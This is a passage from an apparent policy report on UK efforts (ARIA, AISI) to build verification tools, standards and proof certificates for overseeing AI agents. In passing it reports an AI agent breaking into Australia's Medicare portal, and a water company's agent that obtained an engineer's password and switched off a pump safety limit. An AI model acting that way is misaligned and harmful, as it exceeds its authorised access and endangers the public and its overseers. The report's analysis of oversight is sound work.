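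Scaling Trust pays for open-source tools to prevent this. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for tools that help agents establish what their owners want, negotiate, agree on rules and check that everyone follows them. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists seven tooling projects so far. One, Dovetail, designs rules of interaction automatically. Another, ProtoSage and ProtoBench, develops agents that audit the cryptographic rules computers use to communicate, and measures how well those agents perform. A Cambridge team is working on watermarks in robots' movements that could help show which control program a robot is running.

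Some of the money goes to sandboxes built on trusted execution environments. These are sealed areas of a chip that run a program without letting the computer's owner read or change it, and that can produce a signed statement of which program ran. An inspector could use the statement to confirm that a company had run the agent it submitted for testing, but not that the agent was safe.

Two more teams are working on theory. One is studying whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself. The other studies "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. If an ordinary model is right 99% of the time, its user can't tell which 1% of answers are wrong. A good checker would reject nearly all the wrong ones, but only for questions that have a precisely defined right answer. For example, it could help check whether a payment followed the agreed rules, but not whether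 the price was fair.

The tools and agents will then compete in an arena, a contest with open-ended tasks and opponents who try to make them fail. AISI could use the results to design its own tests of groups of agents, though ARIA has not announced any such arrangement. Contestants may also learn to do well in the arena without becoming safer elsewhere, as happens with many AI benchmarks.

These tools work best when both sides agree to use them. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was not negotiating with anybody, so better negotiation rules would not have stopped it. A proof that the portal's software kept outsiders out of non-public files might have done more to stop it.

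### Four routes from research to oversight

| Route | ARIA's link | Who must adopt the work | Evidence they would need | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint funding with AISI | Existing, through the Alignment Project | AISI and developers' safety teams | Other researchers get the same results on current frontier models | The methods work only on small models |
| Technical standards | Possible | Standards bodies, then developers and regulators | Different assessors reach the same verdict on the same system | Companies comply by proving something trivial |
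| Tools for inspectors | Possible | AISI and sector regulators | The tools find faults that someone has deliberately planted | Inspectors accept a certificate without reading its assumptions |
| Government support for AI verification | Possible, as ministers have given no details | Developers, chipmakers and other governments | The check works on a company that is trying to cheat | Nobody has to use the results |

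#### Joint funding with AISI

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as people intend. AISI named ARIA as a partner, along with UK Research and Innovation, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and others. It is unclear how much money, if any, ARIA contributed, so the partnership may have little practical effect.

The two bodies were in contact before that. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* credits the Bletchley summit with showing four of its authors how similar their research plans were. In 2024 Dalrymple described AISI's work as directly informing policy and ARIA's as research that might pay off in three to ten years. ARIA also planned to help AISI think about safety cases for systems with formal guarantees. AISI is the most natural first user of ARIA's results because its staff could try a new method on a frontier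 model and tell a regulator whether it worked. ARIA's researchers would usually have no access to an unreleased model.

#### Technical standards

Narayan said in October that AISI would take "a significant role" in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the institute published its first priorities the same day, in guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models.

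Aviation provides a precedent for including proofs in a standard. Since 2011, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software has set out how manufacturers can use formal proof in place of some tests. A standard for AI systems could similarly require a certificate to identify the exact software version, list the assumptions and specify the checker. ARIA's tools could supply a common format for these certificates.

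A common format would not make a specification adequate, though. A company could prove that its chatbot never produces an answer longer than 10,000 words, but the proof would be useless for oversight. Someone would still have to decide what is worth proving and how much risk is acceptable. Safeguarded AI funds research on how the people affected could take part in such decisions, but Parliament should make them for frontier AI.

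#### Tools for inspectors

In the case of the water company whose agent turned off a pump's safety limit, the regulator might ask for a proof certificate covering the small program that passes the agent's commands to the pumps. This is realistic because the program is simple and nobody would have to verify the agent itself.

But suppose the specification had allowed only someone with an engineer's password to change the limit. The agent had obtained an engineer's password, so it would still have switched off the limit, and the proof would have been valid. A better specification would block any change to the limit over the network and require an engineer to make it at the pumping station. An inspector therefore needs to understand water pumps and stolen passwords as well as how to run a checker.

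The inspector would also have to confirm that the program at the pumping station was the one the proof covers. Ammann treats this as an open problem, along with how a company can let outsiders check a proof without revealing secrets. Cryptographers have a partial answer in zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. They might let a developer prove something about its safeguards without telling attackers how the safeguards work, but researchers still have to adapt them to systems of this size.

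Good free tools can spread even when no law requires their use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's evaluation tools. ARIA's tools will also be open source by default, but somebody has to maintain them. The programme ends in late 2027, and the cyber bill may have little practical effect until about 2028, so ARIA's funding could stop just as inspectors start to need the tools. Ammann lists maintenance among the questions the programme has not settled. AISI could maintain the tools if ministers gave it the staff.

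#### The government's promise on AI verification

On 12 October the Cabinet Office promised to support AI verification and said it would give more details "in the coming months". It did not say that ARIA would be involved. The government uses "verification" to mean checking claims about how companies developed, tested and assessed their AI systems, which is broader than mathematical proof. For example, a verifier might confirm that the model a company released was the one it had tested. The promise follows the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which looked at how to build a market for independent checks.

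ARIA has already commissioned *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI chips with built-in security that could check, and sometimes enforce, rules about their own use. Such chips might make it possible to check whether a training run had passed 10^25 operations without relying on the developer's figures. They could also support an international agreement, because each country could check the others' compliance without inspecting their models. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nuclear treaties have often depended on this kind of checking.

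Britain could not introduce the chips alone, because the leading designers, such as Nvidia, are foreign. The chips already in data centres would also lack the feature. Governments would want evidence that a rich company or a hostile state could not tamper with a chip in its possession. Such tampering is much harder to prevent than an attack on a computer over the internet.

Funding could help British verification firms develop better methods, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the UK could become a leading exporter of AI assurance. But a developer that expects a bad result has little reason to hire a verifier. A law requiring developers to support their safety claims with evidence would give them a reason, and the regulator could decide which proofs and tests to accept.
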